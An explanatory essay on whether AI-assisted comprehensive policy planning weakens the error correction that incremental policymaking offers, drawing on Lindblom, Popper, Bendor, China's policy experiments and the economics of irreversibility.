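# Whether AI-enabled comprehensive planning gives up the error correction of incremental policymaking

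## Small steps, whole plans and the question AI raises

Incrementalism is a method of making public policy through a series of small changes to what already exists, each revised in light of its results. In comprehensive planning, a government instead chooses a whole set of connected policies at once, based on an analysis meant to cover all the important goals, options and effects. Political scientists, economists and philosophers have argued over the two methods since the mid-twentieth century. The usual defence of small steps is based on error correction, the cycle in which a government notices a bad result, traces its cause, decides to change course and does so.

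A common objection to comprehensive planning was that nobody could do the analysis. That objection may no longer hold, because AI models can now read more documents than any committee, predict what a policy might do and search through thousands of variants. A government that trusts such models might attempt changes it once thought too complicated to design, and some of those changes might be hard to undo. Or it might keep taking small steps, but faster and with better information.

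### An administrator faces inflation

The best-known statement of the contrast comes from *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) by Charles Lindblom, a Yale economist and political scientist. Lindblom described two ways a hypothetical administrator could make policy on inflation.

In the more ambitious version, the administrator lists every value that bears on the matter, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. He works out how much of one value is worth how much of another. Then he sets out all possible policies, from strict central control with no prices or markets to no public controls at all. He uses price theory to help predict the effects of each policy and picks the one that yields the most value overall. Lindblom called this the root method because it starts again from fundamentals each time.

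In the modest version, called the branch method, the administrator builds outward from the present situation. He chooses one fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and considers only a few other values that complicate it, without ranking them. He compares a handful of policies, most of them familiar from earlier disputes, and judges their likely effects from experience with similar measures. He expects to reach his goal only partly and then repeat the process.

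Lindblom argued that the branch method differs from the root method in more than thoroughness. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of his article, compares the methods on five points, and the branch method's neglect of options and effects is only one of them. Under the root method, a good policy is the best means to an agreed end, so people must settle the ends first. Under the branch method, people settle their ends as they choose between policies, and the usual sign of a good policy is that analysts agree on it, whatever their reasons.

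Lindblom (1961) gave examples of both points in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. Many policy analysts find it extremely hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have particular policies in front of them. And a group can agree on a sales tax while its members want it for different, even conflicting, reasons. If they had to agree on objectives first, they might never agree on the tax.

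### Step size and completeness of analysis

The two administrators in the inflation example differ in both how much they analyse and how much they are willing to change. The root administrator analyses everything and is ready to consider abolishing markets, while the branch administrator analyses little and changes little. Lindblom distinguished between these two differences twenty years later in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). A policy's step size is how far it departs from the policy already in force, which is separate from how much of the problem the analysis covers.

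He noted that step size runs along a continuum, and again used monetary policy as his example. Raising or lowering the discount rate, the interest rate at which the central bank lends to other banks, is a very small step. Setting up the Federal Reserve System was a larger one, and no one would call abolishing money incremental.

Policymakers can take large or small steps with either full or thin analysis, and each of the four combinations has real or plausible examples. "Planning" ordinarily means large steps with full analysis, and "muddling through" means small steps with thin analysis.

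| | Analysis covers a few options and effects | Analysis is meant to cover everything important |
|---|---|---|
| **Small step** | A central bank moves its discount rate slightly and watches prices | Engineers adjust traffic control on one bridge with a model of most of the relevant factors |
| **Large step** | Franklin D. Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States | The Soviet Union's centrally planned economy |

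Lindblom quotes Charles Hitch, an economist at the research organisation RAND, who thought a simple explicit model could reflect most of the significant factors in controlling traffic on the George Washington Bridge. For a major foreign-policy decision, Hitch thought the share of relevant reality such a model could capture was "almost trivial". Near-complete analysis is therefore possible, but only for narrow problems.

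The New Deal example comes from the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander's *We can work it out* (2024), which groups it with the social reforms of Clement Attlee's post-war government in Britain. In both cases, the reformers had a vision of the society they wanted but did not plan every detail. The New Deal's cell is debatable, since it was also a series of separate programmes, and its step size depends on whether one counts the package or the parts. The Soviet entry reflects the complete analysis that planners attempted but did not achieve.

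Lindblom argued in 1979 that a quick succession of small changes can alter the status quo more, and sooner, than a large change that comes only rarely. How far a country's policy moves in ten years depends on how often it decides as well as on the size of each step. This matters for AI because anything that shortens the interval between steps could remake a whole area of policy without one large decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2025), the political scientist Fernando Filgueiras describes something similar in how governments adopt AI itself, where "silent, incremental" reforms together change how governments produce the knowledge they act on.

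### What more computing can supply

Lindblom would not compromise on the right-hand column of the table. He wrote in 1979 that no person, committee or research team can complete the analysis of a complex problem, even with all the resources of modern computing, because too many values conflict, there are too many possible policies, and their consequences extend into an uncertain future. He argued that analysts do better to choose what they leave out than to aim at completeness and leave things out by accident.

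Computers in 1979 had a small fraction of the power they have now, so some of these reasons may be weaker today. Lindblom's 1961 paper helps show which ones, because it treats the limits separately. Some are limits of intellect, because people can grasp, calculate and remember only so much. The federal budget document then ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings, and Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could know it well enough to make the thousands of comparisons a full review would need. Dividing the work helped only partly, since the parts depend on one another and someone at the top still had to fit them together. A current language model can read such a document quickly and compare any part with any other, so this part of the 1961 argument is now much weaker.

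Computing helps with missing information when the facts exist but are scattered across departments. It helps much less when nobody has recorded them or when subordinates deliberately misreport them. Lindblom listed such misreporting among the ordinary troubles of large organisations.

People would still disagree about values even with unlimited computing power. One citizen may want lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them as a means to full employment. Elections do not settle such disagreements, because voters may not support all of their candidate's policies, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. A computer can work out what follows from any weighting of the values, but it cannot make people agree on one. AI may still help people reach agreement. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) reports experiments with more than 5,000 participants in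 which a language-model system called the Habermas Machine wrote better statements of a group's shared opinion than human mediators did. Agreeing on a statement is closer to Lindblom's branch method, in which people agree on a text or a policy, than to the root method, in which they rank ends.

Computing can partly solve the problem of unknown options. A computer can quickly run through a list of policies or vary the numbers in a given design, but someone has to define the range it searches. Language models loosen this limit because they can generate policies the staff hadn't thought of, though nobody can show that the resulting list is complete.

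The uncertain future is the hardest of the three to overcome with computation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher argued that nobody can predict society's future course, because the growth of knowledge affects what happens in society and nobody can know today what people will only discover later. This argument is strongest against plans that run for decades and gives little reason to distrust a forecast of next year's tax receipts.

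Jonathan Bendor (2015), a political scientist at Stanford, judged in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's critique of the comprehensive method had held up well, and that its main component was the limits of human cognition. Bendor wrote before the present generation of AI, which changes that component more than the others. The case against complete analysis therefore now depends more on values, options and the future than it did in 2015.

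### Popper's engineers

Popper had drawn a related contrast between "piecemeal" and "utopian" social engineering in a 1940 lecture, reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* by the technology blogger leontrolski (2022). The utopian engineer begins with a blueprint for society as a whole. The piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evils and works from blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts, where a mistake does limited damage and readjustment is not very difficult. Popper's "piecemeal" is broader than Lindblom's "incremental", because a country's first system of health insurance changes only one institution but may be a very large change from existing policy. Popper also answered the objection that mechanical engineers plan entire factories in advance. He replied that they can do so because earlier engineers had already made the mistakes, and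 that wholesale design works only within the range of that experience. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether a simulated trial can substitute for this kind of experience.

### Forecasting, simulation and optimisation

Most AI in government has little to do with comprehensive planning. Medaglia notes that public servants still see generative AI largely as a way to save time, and many of the uses he lists are administrative, such as processing claims and checking documents. Here, AI-enabled planning means using AI to choose policies, and it consists of three functions. A carbon tax can illustrate all three. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes the question a government faces about whether people will drive less or simply absorb the cost.

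A forecast predicts an outcome, such as the fall in miles driven after two years, but need not explain how it comes about. Forecasts can also concern politics. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Models receive only evidence from before a decision and must predict whether the policy passes, which groups it affects and whether they gain or lose. A government that uses such forecasts to find out what can pass may well end up with modest proposals, since, as Lindblom observed, the politically relevant options are usually close to existing policy.

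Simulation models how the people involved respond. In older agent-based models, programmers wrote each simulated person's decision rules by hand, which limited the method to behaviour that researchers already understood well. Researchers now replace those rules with language models, which generate, for example, the response to the tax of a simulated commuter with a given income and no nearby railway station. Simulating people does not always produce the best forecast. In the PolicyCast experiments, a model that took in all the evidence together forecast better than a set of simulated stakeholders who each handled part of it.

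Optimisation runs the other way, from the desired result back to the policy. Let P be the set of policies under consideration, f(p) the outcome that a policy model predicts for policy p, and V a score for how good an outcome is. Optimisation searches P for the policy with the highest V(f(p)), such as the combination of tax rate, exemptions and rebates that scores best. More computing power speeds up this search, but Lindblom's remaining objections concern its inputs: V is disputed because values conflict, P is incomplete because some options are unknown, and f is unreliable because the future is uncertain.

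Optimisation also provides an argument for large steps. Alexander borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, a hilly landscape in which each point is a combination of policies and the height is how well society does under it. A government that only steps uphill will usually stop at a local optimum, a minor hilltop with a higher peak somewhere across a valley. He therefore thinks Popper's choice between changing single institutions and changing the whole of society is a false one, and favours tackling sets of interlocking problems together, even if things get worse for a while. The geometry is sound, but a government can act on the argument only if someone knows where the higher peak is before the country enters the valley. Alexander himself thinks the Soviet record gives good reason to doubt that planners can have such knowledge of a whole society.

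### Larger steps, or less reversible ones

The same tools could support quite different ways of governing. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) recommends simulating many options early in planning to support, and never replace, human decision-makers. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) proposes using AI to help state and local governments make more agile decisions about complex problems under uncertainty, which is closer to Lindblom's incremental "branch" method than to his comprehensive "root" method. Neither proposal requires a government to take larger steps. Whether governments take them anyway will depend on how much they trust the models, and so partly on how accurate the forecasts are.

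Correcting mistakes also depends on reversibility as well as step size. Reversibility is how fully, cheaply and quickly a government can undo a policy's effects, which may outlast the law that caused them. A one-year suspension of a national sales tax is a large step that ends on a known date, while draining one wetland for one road is a small step that nobody can undo. A government using AI could therefore attempt something large and plan in advance how to reverse it. It could also keep its steps small and still lose the ability to correct them, for instance if each step made it more dependent on a system it could no longer do without.

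The question is whether AI leads governments to take larger steps, steps that are harder to reverse, or both. Answering it requires comparing what a government does with AI to what the same government would have done without it, since a government that enacts a sweeping reform with a model's help might have enacted it anyway.

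## How small steps correct mistakes, and where they fail

How much a government loses by taking larger or less reversible steps depends on how well it corrects mistakes in small, reversible ones. Small steps make each of the four stages of error correction, from noticing a bad result to carrying out a change, easier in some ways. They also make some stages harder in other ways, and for certain policies they lead governments to the wrong conclusion.

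For example, a ministry might pay employers a subsidy when they hire someone who has been out of work for a year. About half of these people currently find a job within the next twelve months. The ministry raises the subsidy slightly, hoping that more of them will.

### Noticing a bad result

To notice a bad result, a government needs a record of what happened and an expectation to compare it with. Small steps make the expectation easier to form. A ministry that slightly changes a subsidy has years of figures from the old one, so it knows what an ordinary year looks like. A country that replaces its whole system of unemployment benefits has nothing comparable. Lindblom made a similar point in his 1959 article, in a passage that a blog reposted as *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012). He wrote that administrators know something about policies that resemble past ones, while unfamiliar proposals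 are typically "unpredictable in their consequences".

Harm that the ministry isn't looking for is a harder problem, especially because the branch method leaves out important effects by design. Lindblom relied on other people to notice them. In the United States, he wrote, "almost every interest has its watchdog", meaning an agency or pressure group that looks after it. Watchdogs can repair damage done by other agencies or prevent it. Small steps help with both, because a group can more easily predict what an agency will do next if the agency stays close to known policy.

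In 1961, Lindblom gave the example of a president and his advisers who agree on a much larger highway programme for the sake of defence, traffic and economic development. They ignore road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, the destruction of homes and much else. Once the programme reaches Congress, the states and the toll-road authorities raise some of what the advisers ignored. Other groups wait and put pressure on the officials who build the roads. Years later, churchmen realise that people are out driving on Sundays instead of attending services, and look for ways to stop it. Nobody ever compares all these effects. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment, in which people with different aims adjust to one another's decisions without agreeing on goals or even recognising a common problem.

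Lindblom did not claim that every interest has a strong enough watchdog, and he conceded that one agency may destroy something before another can protect it. He answered that central planners can lose important values too. His argument also requires the parties to have independent sources of information. Ten agencies that rely on the same faulty statistics will miss the same problems, and Lindblom noted that officials sometimes agree only because they share the same ignorance. Some interests, such as those of people not yet born, have no watchdog.

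### Tracing the cause

Suppose fewer jobseekers find work in the year after the subsidy rises. The cause could be the subsidy or a recession. To find out, the ministry's statisticians need to estimate the treatment effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the change. This is easier if the ministry changed only the subsidy. If it had also changed benefits, training and the minimum wage in the same month, they would have little means of separating the four effects. Popper favored piecemeal engineering partly because a reformer who changes too much at once can't disentangle causes from effects.

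But a small change usually has a small effect, and small effects are difficult to tell from chance. Suppose the ministry assigns jobseekers at random to the old subsidy or the new one. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who find work under the old subsidy and p₂ the share under the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the effect if it is real, to 80%.

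| Share finding work, old and new subsidy | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 58% | about 600 |
| 50% and 54% | about 2,500 |
| 50% and 52% | about 10,000 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a test needs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the effect is proportional to the size of the step, and the ministry divides a reform into k equal steps and tests each on fresh groups, each test needs about k² times as many people as a single test of the whole reform, and the full series needs about k³ times as many. Two steps of two points each would take about 20,000 people per group in total, compared with 2,500 for a single four-point step.

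A large country can reach such numbers more easily than a town can. The ministry could also leave one group on the original subsidy for several years and measure the combined effect of all the increases, though it would not learn which increases produced it. If everyone gets the higher subsidy on the same day, there is no comparison group, however small the increase.

Lindblom thought correction could often work without this stage. The churchmen in his example can campaign against Sunday driving without connecting their empty pews to the highway programme. Treating symptoms may be enough when each one can be dealt with separately. It works poorly when the cause keeps producing new symptoms, because each one then gets its own fix.

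### Deciding to change course

To change course, people in authority must believe the evidence and have enough support to act on it. In the example, the minister or the legislature would decide, and they would have little to lose by reversing a small increase, since nobody has staked a career on it and few employers have reorganised their businesses around it. Lindblom observed in 1979 that governments can make small changes quickly because such changes don't stir up deep antagonisms. Small changes should usually be quick to reverse for the same reason.

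Still, a small mistake may survive because it is small. The employers who receive the subsidy have a clear reason to defend it, while each taxpayer loses too little to campaign for repeal. The branch method also lets people with conflicting aims pass a sales tax without settling which aim it should serve, so they may later disagree about whether it has failed. If the tax raises money but people spend as much as before, those who wanted revenue will call it a success and those who wanted to restrain spending won't.

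Vetoes can block a correction as easily as they can block the original policy. If five bodies must all consent to a correction, and each independently does so four times out of five, it passes only about a third of the time. In 1979 Lindblom accepted that the many veto powers in American politics made even small moves difficult and too infrequent, but he blamed the vetoes, not incrementalism. That is fair, since a comprehensive plan would have to get past the same bodies. Still, a method that relies on frequent revision is less safe where revision is rare. *Lindblom's lament*, an article on the "persistent pull of the status quo", considers the possibility that even small changes may not happen.

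### Carrying out the change

To correct a mistake, an agency needs legal authority, money, staff and a workable arrangement to return to. Officials can lower the hiring subsidy by changing a number in a payment system. A small step usually leaves the earlier arrangement in place, but a government that has closed its employment offices and dismissed the staff has to reopen them and hire staff before it can go back.

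Small steps can become harder to reverse as they accumulate. Kawai, Lang and Li study policy "kludges", clumsy additions that patch a policy instead of replacing it. In their account, lawmakers cannot remove just the bad rule, because it may have become entangled with good ones. Their example is the US Affordable Care Act of 2010, which used mandates, subsidies and insurance exchanges to fill gaps in an existing patchwork of private and public insurance. Both supporters and opponents commonly considered it too complex, but the simpler alternatives would have required a complete overhaul that was politically infeasible. A legislature might easily have reversed any one layer of such a patchwork in the year after adding it, but twenty years later other rules may depend on that layer.

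### Reforms that work only together

In Alexander's hilly landscape, a government that only steps uphill can stop at a local optimum. An invented example shows how this affects error correction. A government with a planned economy is considering whether to let factories choose what to make and whether to let prices move. The present system scores 0. If factories are free but prices are still fixed, factories make whatever the distorted prices reward, and the score falls to −2. If prices are free but factories still follow orders, customers pay more for the same goods, and the score falls to −1. With both reforms, the score rises to +5.

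A government that tries the reforms one at a time, and keeps only those that help, will reverse both. All four stages can work: officials notice a real loss, identify its cause correctly, decide to reverse the reform, and do so. They still never reach +5, because neither trial shows them what the two reforms would do together.

The government can get round this by introducing both reforms in one city, which limits the trial's area but not its contents. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe "experimental zones" that worked this way. The central government gave places such as Shenzhen broad powers to try out bundles of policies together. A large change in Shenzhen was still a small step for the country as a whole. But some reforms, such as a new national currency, are hard to try out in one city, and the results of many other trials are less clear because goods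 and workers cross the city's boundary.

Small steps can also mislead when a policy works only past a threshold. Suppose each person with a disease would infect four others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine gives complete protection. With 60% of people vaccinated, each case still infects 1.6 others on average, so an outbreak grows. Above 75%, it dies out. A government that raised coverage from 50% to 60% and looked only at whether outbreaks still occurred might conclude that vaccination was useless. Harm can have a threshold too. If a country raises its fishing quota slightly every year, each increase may look safe because catches stay good until the remaining fish can no longer replenish the stock.

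Governments can watch something closer to the mechanism, such as the number of people each case infects or the number of fish left to breed. But they must first understand the mechanism, which requires some of the analysis the branch method was meant to spare them. If crossing the threshold is irreversible, it hardly matters that the last step was small. Stopping earlier would have mattered because of its option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

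### Why gradual price decontrol invites hoarding

Splitting a reform into steps can change how people behave, so that the partial reform does worse than either the old policy or the full reform. The economist van Wijnbergen (1991) made this argument in *Should Price Reform Proceed Gradually or in a "Big Bang?"* about countries such as Poland and the Soviet Union, which were moving away from state-set prices. He favoured freeing prices all at once.

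His reason was hoarding. In an invented example, the official price of a kilo of sugar is 10, and everyone expects it to be 20 once the state stops controlling it. The government raises the price by 2 every quarter, so it reaches 20 after five increases. Storing a kilo for a quarter costs 0.50, including lost interest. A trader who holds a kilo back for a quarter therefore gains 1.50, and traders profit by waiting until the last increase to sell. Households have the same reason to buy early. If the government had moved straight to 20 and nobody expected a further rise, a trader would lose 0.50 for every quarter of waiting and would do better to sell.

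This helps explain why, early in such programmes, output often goes up while shortages seem to get worse, a puzzle that van Wijnbergen raised. Factories make more sugar in response to the higher price, but the extra goes into warehouses and kitchen cupboards. Officials see a real shortage but are likely to misread it as evidence that higher prices don't bring more goods to the shops, when the actual cause is that people expect prices to rise again. The small step is therefore a misleading test of the full reform. *Intertemporal speculation, shortages and the political economy of price reform* (1992), the published version of the argument, adds that opponents of decontrol often claim that supply will barely respond, and that this claim becomes more persuasive when no strong response appears. Reformers then look like failures early on and may lose office or restore the controls.

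The argument is limited to goods that people can store, so it has little bearing on haircuts or bus fares. People can also hoard before a single large increase if they see it coming, though for a shorter time. On the figures above, hoarding would not be profitable if the government raised the price by less than 0.50 a quarter, but the reform would then take more than five years, and prices would stay distorted for most of that time.

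China is a counterexample because it liberalised gradually from 1978 to 1992 with a fairly stable price level, as McKinnon (1993) pointed out in *Gradual Versus Rapid Liberalization in Socialist Economies*. Part of the explanation may be that, for many goods, factories delivered a planned quota at the official price and sold anything beyond it at a market price. A producer with an extra tonne of steel could get the market price immediately, so had no reason to wait for the next official increase. But when news spread in 1988 that the leadership intended to free many of the remaining prices, shoppers began panic buying, and the leadership postponed the plan. Van Wijnbergen's case is therefore strongest against raising an official price in a series of expected steps, and weaker against gradual reform in general.

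### Speed and delayed harm

Critics also complain that small steps are too slow. Lindblom replied that frequent small changes can outpace rare large ones. For example, a country that moves one unit a year goes further in ten years than one that makes a single six-unit reform each decade. He doubted that governments could take large steps as often as small ones, because large ones provoke more resistance. Frequent steps also give governments more chances to correct mistakes.

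Small steps allow mistakes to be corrected only if the results of one step arrive before the next. A ministry can learn within about a year how a subsidy has affected hiring, but a change to pension rules may take decades to show its full effect on poverty in old age. If harm takes ten years to appear and the government takes a step every year, it will have taken about ten steps before anyone sees the harm from the first. It will in effect have made one large change, without the analysis people normally expect of one. Lindblom allowed for such delays in 1961, when he wrote that a neglected value may move nobody to act until a decade later. He used the point to show that correction does eventually come, but a policy can change a great deal in the meantime.

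The delay before evidence of a policy's effects arrives limits how fast a government can safely act, even when each step is small. A government that makes decisions more often without getting that evidence sooner gives up some of its ability to correct them.

### Dror, Etzioni and the charge of conservatism

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror (1964), in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?*, set out three conditions for incrementalism to work. Present policies must be broadly satisfactory. The problems must stay much the same over time, and so must the means of dealing with them. A country with a disastrous health service, for example, gains little from adjusting it slightly, and experience of past policy is of limited help with a new disease. Dror also worried that Lindblom's article would give officials a respectable excuse for inertia.

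The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) shared this worry and proposed an alternative in *Mixed-Scanning*. He compared policymaking to observing the weather with two cameras, a wide-angle one that covers the whole sky in little detail and a second that examines the areas where the first has found something unusual. He argued that a government should likewise review a broad range of options roughly and study a few closely. It should also separate fundamental decisions, which set a direction, from the small ones that follow. For example, American defence spending rose steeply at the start of the Korean War, and later budgets made modest adjustments around the new level. Someone who looked only at the later budgets would see incrementalism and miss the most important decision.

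Mixed scanning deals with part of the problem of local optima, because its broad, rough review of options may find a policy that nobody would reach by small changes. But officials have to recognise in time which decisions are fundamental, and that is often clear only afterwards. A rough review can also miss the defects that would ruin such a policy, which tend to be in the details.

In 1979, Lindblom answered the charge that incrementalism is conservative by arguing that a method fast enough to transform a policy within a decade need not protect the status quo. *Incrementalism and Its Alternatives* also disputes the common view that incrementalism serves existing power. These replies show that small steps can serve radical ends, but not that they usually do. The parties to mutual adjustment differ in strength, and Etzioni objected that the outcome will favour the strongest.

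Large departures from existing policy do occur. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, research since Lindblom suggests that they may follow a crisis, a wave of public feeling or many years of experience with a policy. But they are difficult to carry out, and the agencies responsible often end up proceeding incrementally. So even a government that takes a large step may need the four stages afterwards.

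### Bendor's tests of the theory

By the 1990s this debate had become inconclusive, partly because the claims were informal. Bendor (1995), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, modeled them mathematically to find out when they hold. He considered three claims separately: that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly, that it helps to have several decision-makers work on it, and that it is best to look for new policies close to the existing one.

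Bendor found that repeated attempts and multiple decision-makers do help when policy areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. Under other realistic kinds of conflict, even these claims are wrong. A made-up case, simpler than Bendor's model, shows how. A roads department widens a street, which improves traffic by 3 points and worsens air quality by 4. The environment department responds by closing a lane elsewhere, which improves air quality by 3 points and worsens traffic by 4. Each department has improved its own measure, yet traffic and air quality are both 1 point worse than before, and every further round lowers each by another point. Lindblom's watchdogs therefore protect the public only when their corrections do less harm than they repair.

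The claim about searching nearby held up even less well, and Bendor concluded that it is invalid in many plausible situations. Another invented case suggests one reason. Policies score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and a policy close to the present one is as likely to be slightly worse as slightly better. A country whose policy scores 90 and a country whose policy scores 10 both have a 50% chance of improving by trying something nearby. Picking at random from the whole range gives the first country only a 10% chance of improving, but gives the second a 90% chance. This agrees with Dror's first condition, that small steps suit countries whose policies already work fairly well.

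The random pick is attractive only if the country can drop a policy that turns out badly. Error correction therefore supports some large steps as well as small ones, because a government that can reliably notice and reverse a failure can risk trying a policy far from its present one.

In 2015, Bendor wrote that his 1995 claim that incrementalism had faded away was badly off the mark in one important respect. Incrementalism had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but three of its parts were flourishing, especially in computer science and operations research: searching near the present solution, adapting it repeatedly and using many minds. *Assessing incrementalism* reaches a similarly qualified conclusion about how well the theory describes government policymaking.

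*Jonathan Bendor* (Clausen, 2015), an article for Stanford's business school, illustrates this view with a hypothetical hospital whose patients miss appointments. A team of staff and patients divides up the problem, copies what has worked at other hospitals and discovers that reminders work better 24 hours ahead than 72. It also finds that some patients have no childcare, so the hospital provides it on site. The team borrows larger ideas when small steps aren't enough.

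Bendor was intrigued that the surviving parts of incrementalism often appear together with optimisation, which Lindblom had assigned to the opposite approach. Computer scientists combine the two when they train a neural network, making a very long series of small adjustments and using an explicit score to choose each one.

### What China learned from its policy trials

In theory, governments can learn from small trials. The economists Wang and Yang tested how well China's government does this. China often tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that mention such trials, and identified 633 policy experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The experiments lasted a little over two years on average, and about 46% of the policies never became national.

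That last figure counts in favour of trials, because the central government stopped almost half of these policies before they reached the whole country, even though it had expected them all to do fairly well. It seldom cancelled failed experiments openly. Most stopped expanding, which spared officials the embarrassment of a formal reversal.

The government did less well at tracing causes. Its planning commission wanted trial sites to be "fairly representative" of the country. But Wang and Yang found that in 80.7% of the experiments, the places that took part had a higher average income per person in the year before the trial than those that didn't. Careers and connections explain nearly half of this bias. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to win promotion, which gave ambitious ones a reason to volunteer. When a new minister had previously worked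 in a province, that province received 28.8% more experiments from the ministry.

Local governments also tried harder during a trial. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant policy area by about 5%. Wang and Yang found no such increase elsewhere once the policy became national. The trial results therefore reflected both the policy and extra spending that most of the country would not get.

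The central government's decisions suggest that it only partly allowed for this. During a trial, some counties received more money from land sales because of their terrain and changes in interest rates, which had nothing to do with the quality of the policy. Yet when a county's land revenue doubled, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Overall, Wang and Yang estimate that policies' effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller beyond the trial sites.

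A reform that gave counties more control over their finances shows how the choice of trial sites can mislead. The first counties to take part were much richer than the rest, and richer counties gained from the reform. Later rounds included poorer counties, whose economies did worse under it. Wang and Yang projected that extending the reform nationwide would have had no net effect, with gains in some counties and losses in others. A decision based on the first two years would have missed almost all the counties that lost. The experiment lasted more than a decade and reached over a thousand counties, and the government never made the reform national.

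There may be good reasons to start with stronger sites. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) argues that places better at adjusting the details of a policy can produce useful experience for others, citing a Chinese trial of agricultural catastrophe insurance. Wang and Yang's data give this explanation limited support. If it were the main reason for choosing stronger sites, the least representative sites should have been in complicated experiments, such as those involving several ministries. But the sites in single-ministry experiments were slightly less representative.

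The main findings, which also appear in the journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), show that a small trial can mislead when the officials who run it benefit from its success. Lindblom's independent parties, such as a watchdog with no stake in the promotion of local leaders, would have helped. The findings do not show that China would have done better without trials, because the economists did not compare its system with one that adopts policies nationally without testing them.

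China has since run fewer local trials. The number of new trials peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) used millions of policy documents to show that tighter central control since 2013 had reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

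## What the ability to undo a policy is worth

A trial is useful only if the government can still act on the result. When China's ministries let a failed experiment lapse, most of the country still had its old policy, so there was little to undo. A government that has already applied a policy everywhere needs a way to reverse it, and the size of a policy change is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed.

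A rule that permits only small steps does not ensure that each step can be undone, and it can rule out large policies that can later be ended. It would have forbidden the British government's pandemic wage scheme, which began in 2020, paid up to 80% of the wages of millions of workers whose employers had no work for them, and ended in September 2021. The same rule would allow a records office to shred one box of old land deeds to free a shelf, even though the office could never get them back.

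### What makes policies hard to undo

The Yale law professor Yair Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, calls a policy irreversible if it, or a significant part of its effects, can never be undone. Few policies are irreversible in that strict sense. More often, reversal is slow, expensive or incomplete.

Sunk costs are money and effort that nobody can get back. Listokin's examples include weapons systems and factory equipment whose only use is to comply with a regulation. Sunk costs are a reason to hesitate before adopting a policy, but not a reason to keep it, because the money is gone either way. Firms that have bought the equipment may still oppose repeal, since it would spare their new competitors the expense.

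Physical and ecological harm continues after the policy that caused it stops. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) describe a lake where nutrients from sewage cause algae to multiply and trout to decline. If the town then diverts the sewage, the trout may still never recover. The algae have absorbed nutrients and carry them to the bottom when they sink, where the nutrients recycle, and a less desirable fish may have taken the trout's place. If the town had acted when pollution was lower, the trout might have come back, though perhaps only after many years.

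People also come to depend on policies. Suppose a government subsidises mortgages and this raises house prices. Later buyers gain little, because they pay more for their houses, but they would lose a great deal if the subsidy ended. To end it, the government would have to compensate them or defeat them politically, even if everyone agreed the subsidy had been a mistake.

The loss of skills and records is harder to notice. The former staff of a closed agency gradually forget how the old system ran, and a government that stops collecting the old statistics may not be able to tell whether going back would help.

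Finally, the law can entrench a policy. An amendment to the US Constitution needs large majorities in Congress or the state legislatures, and then the consent of three-quarters of the states. Repealing an amendment requires the same. Repealing an ordinary statute takes only the usual approval of both houses and the president, and American legislatures may not pass statutes that bind their successors. Agencies can change their own rules more easily still, after giving notice and considering the public's comments.

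### Collingridge's dilemma

Several of these obstacles grow with time. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma this creates. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

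*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only when people deploy it, scale it up and build social and economic life around it. The process that reveals the effects therefore also makes people dependent on the technology, so mistakes become harder to correct as they become easier to notice.

The dilemma applies to policies as well as machines, but it affects some policies less than others. A city that raises its parking charges will soon see the effects and can easily lower the charges again. A government may also know enough about similar decisions to avoid a big mistake, even if it knows little about the particular case.

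Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma more often than they engage with Collingridge's ideas for dealing with it. He wanted governments to keep several technical options open, limit entrenchment and prefer technologies that still work tolerably when someone has made an error. He also favoured many small units over a few large ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. A country can replace two bad power stations without much trouble if it has forty small ones, but not if it has only two giant ones. But small stations may produce more expensive electricity, so the country has to decide how much that flexibility is worth.

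### Waiting for information

Economists had proposed a way to value flexibility a few years earlier. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered projects that destroy part of the natural environment. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would damage public forests.

A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and compares the totals. But if the government spares the forest this year, it can still build the road next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, whereas if it builds now, it can't use anything it learns later. Because the conventional analysis ignores this future information, it recommends irreversible projects too often, even for a government that doesn't mind risk.

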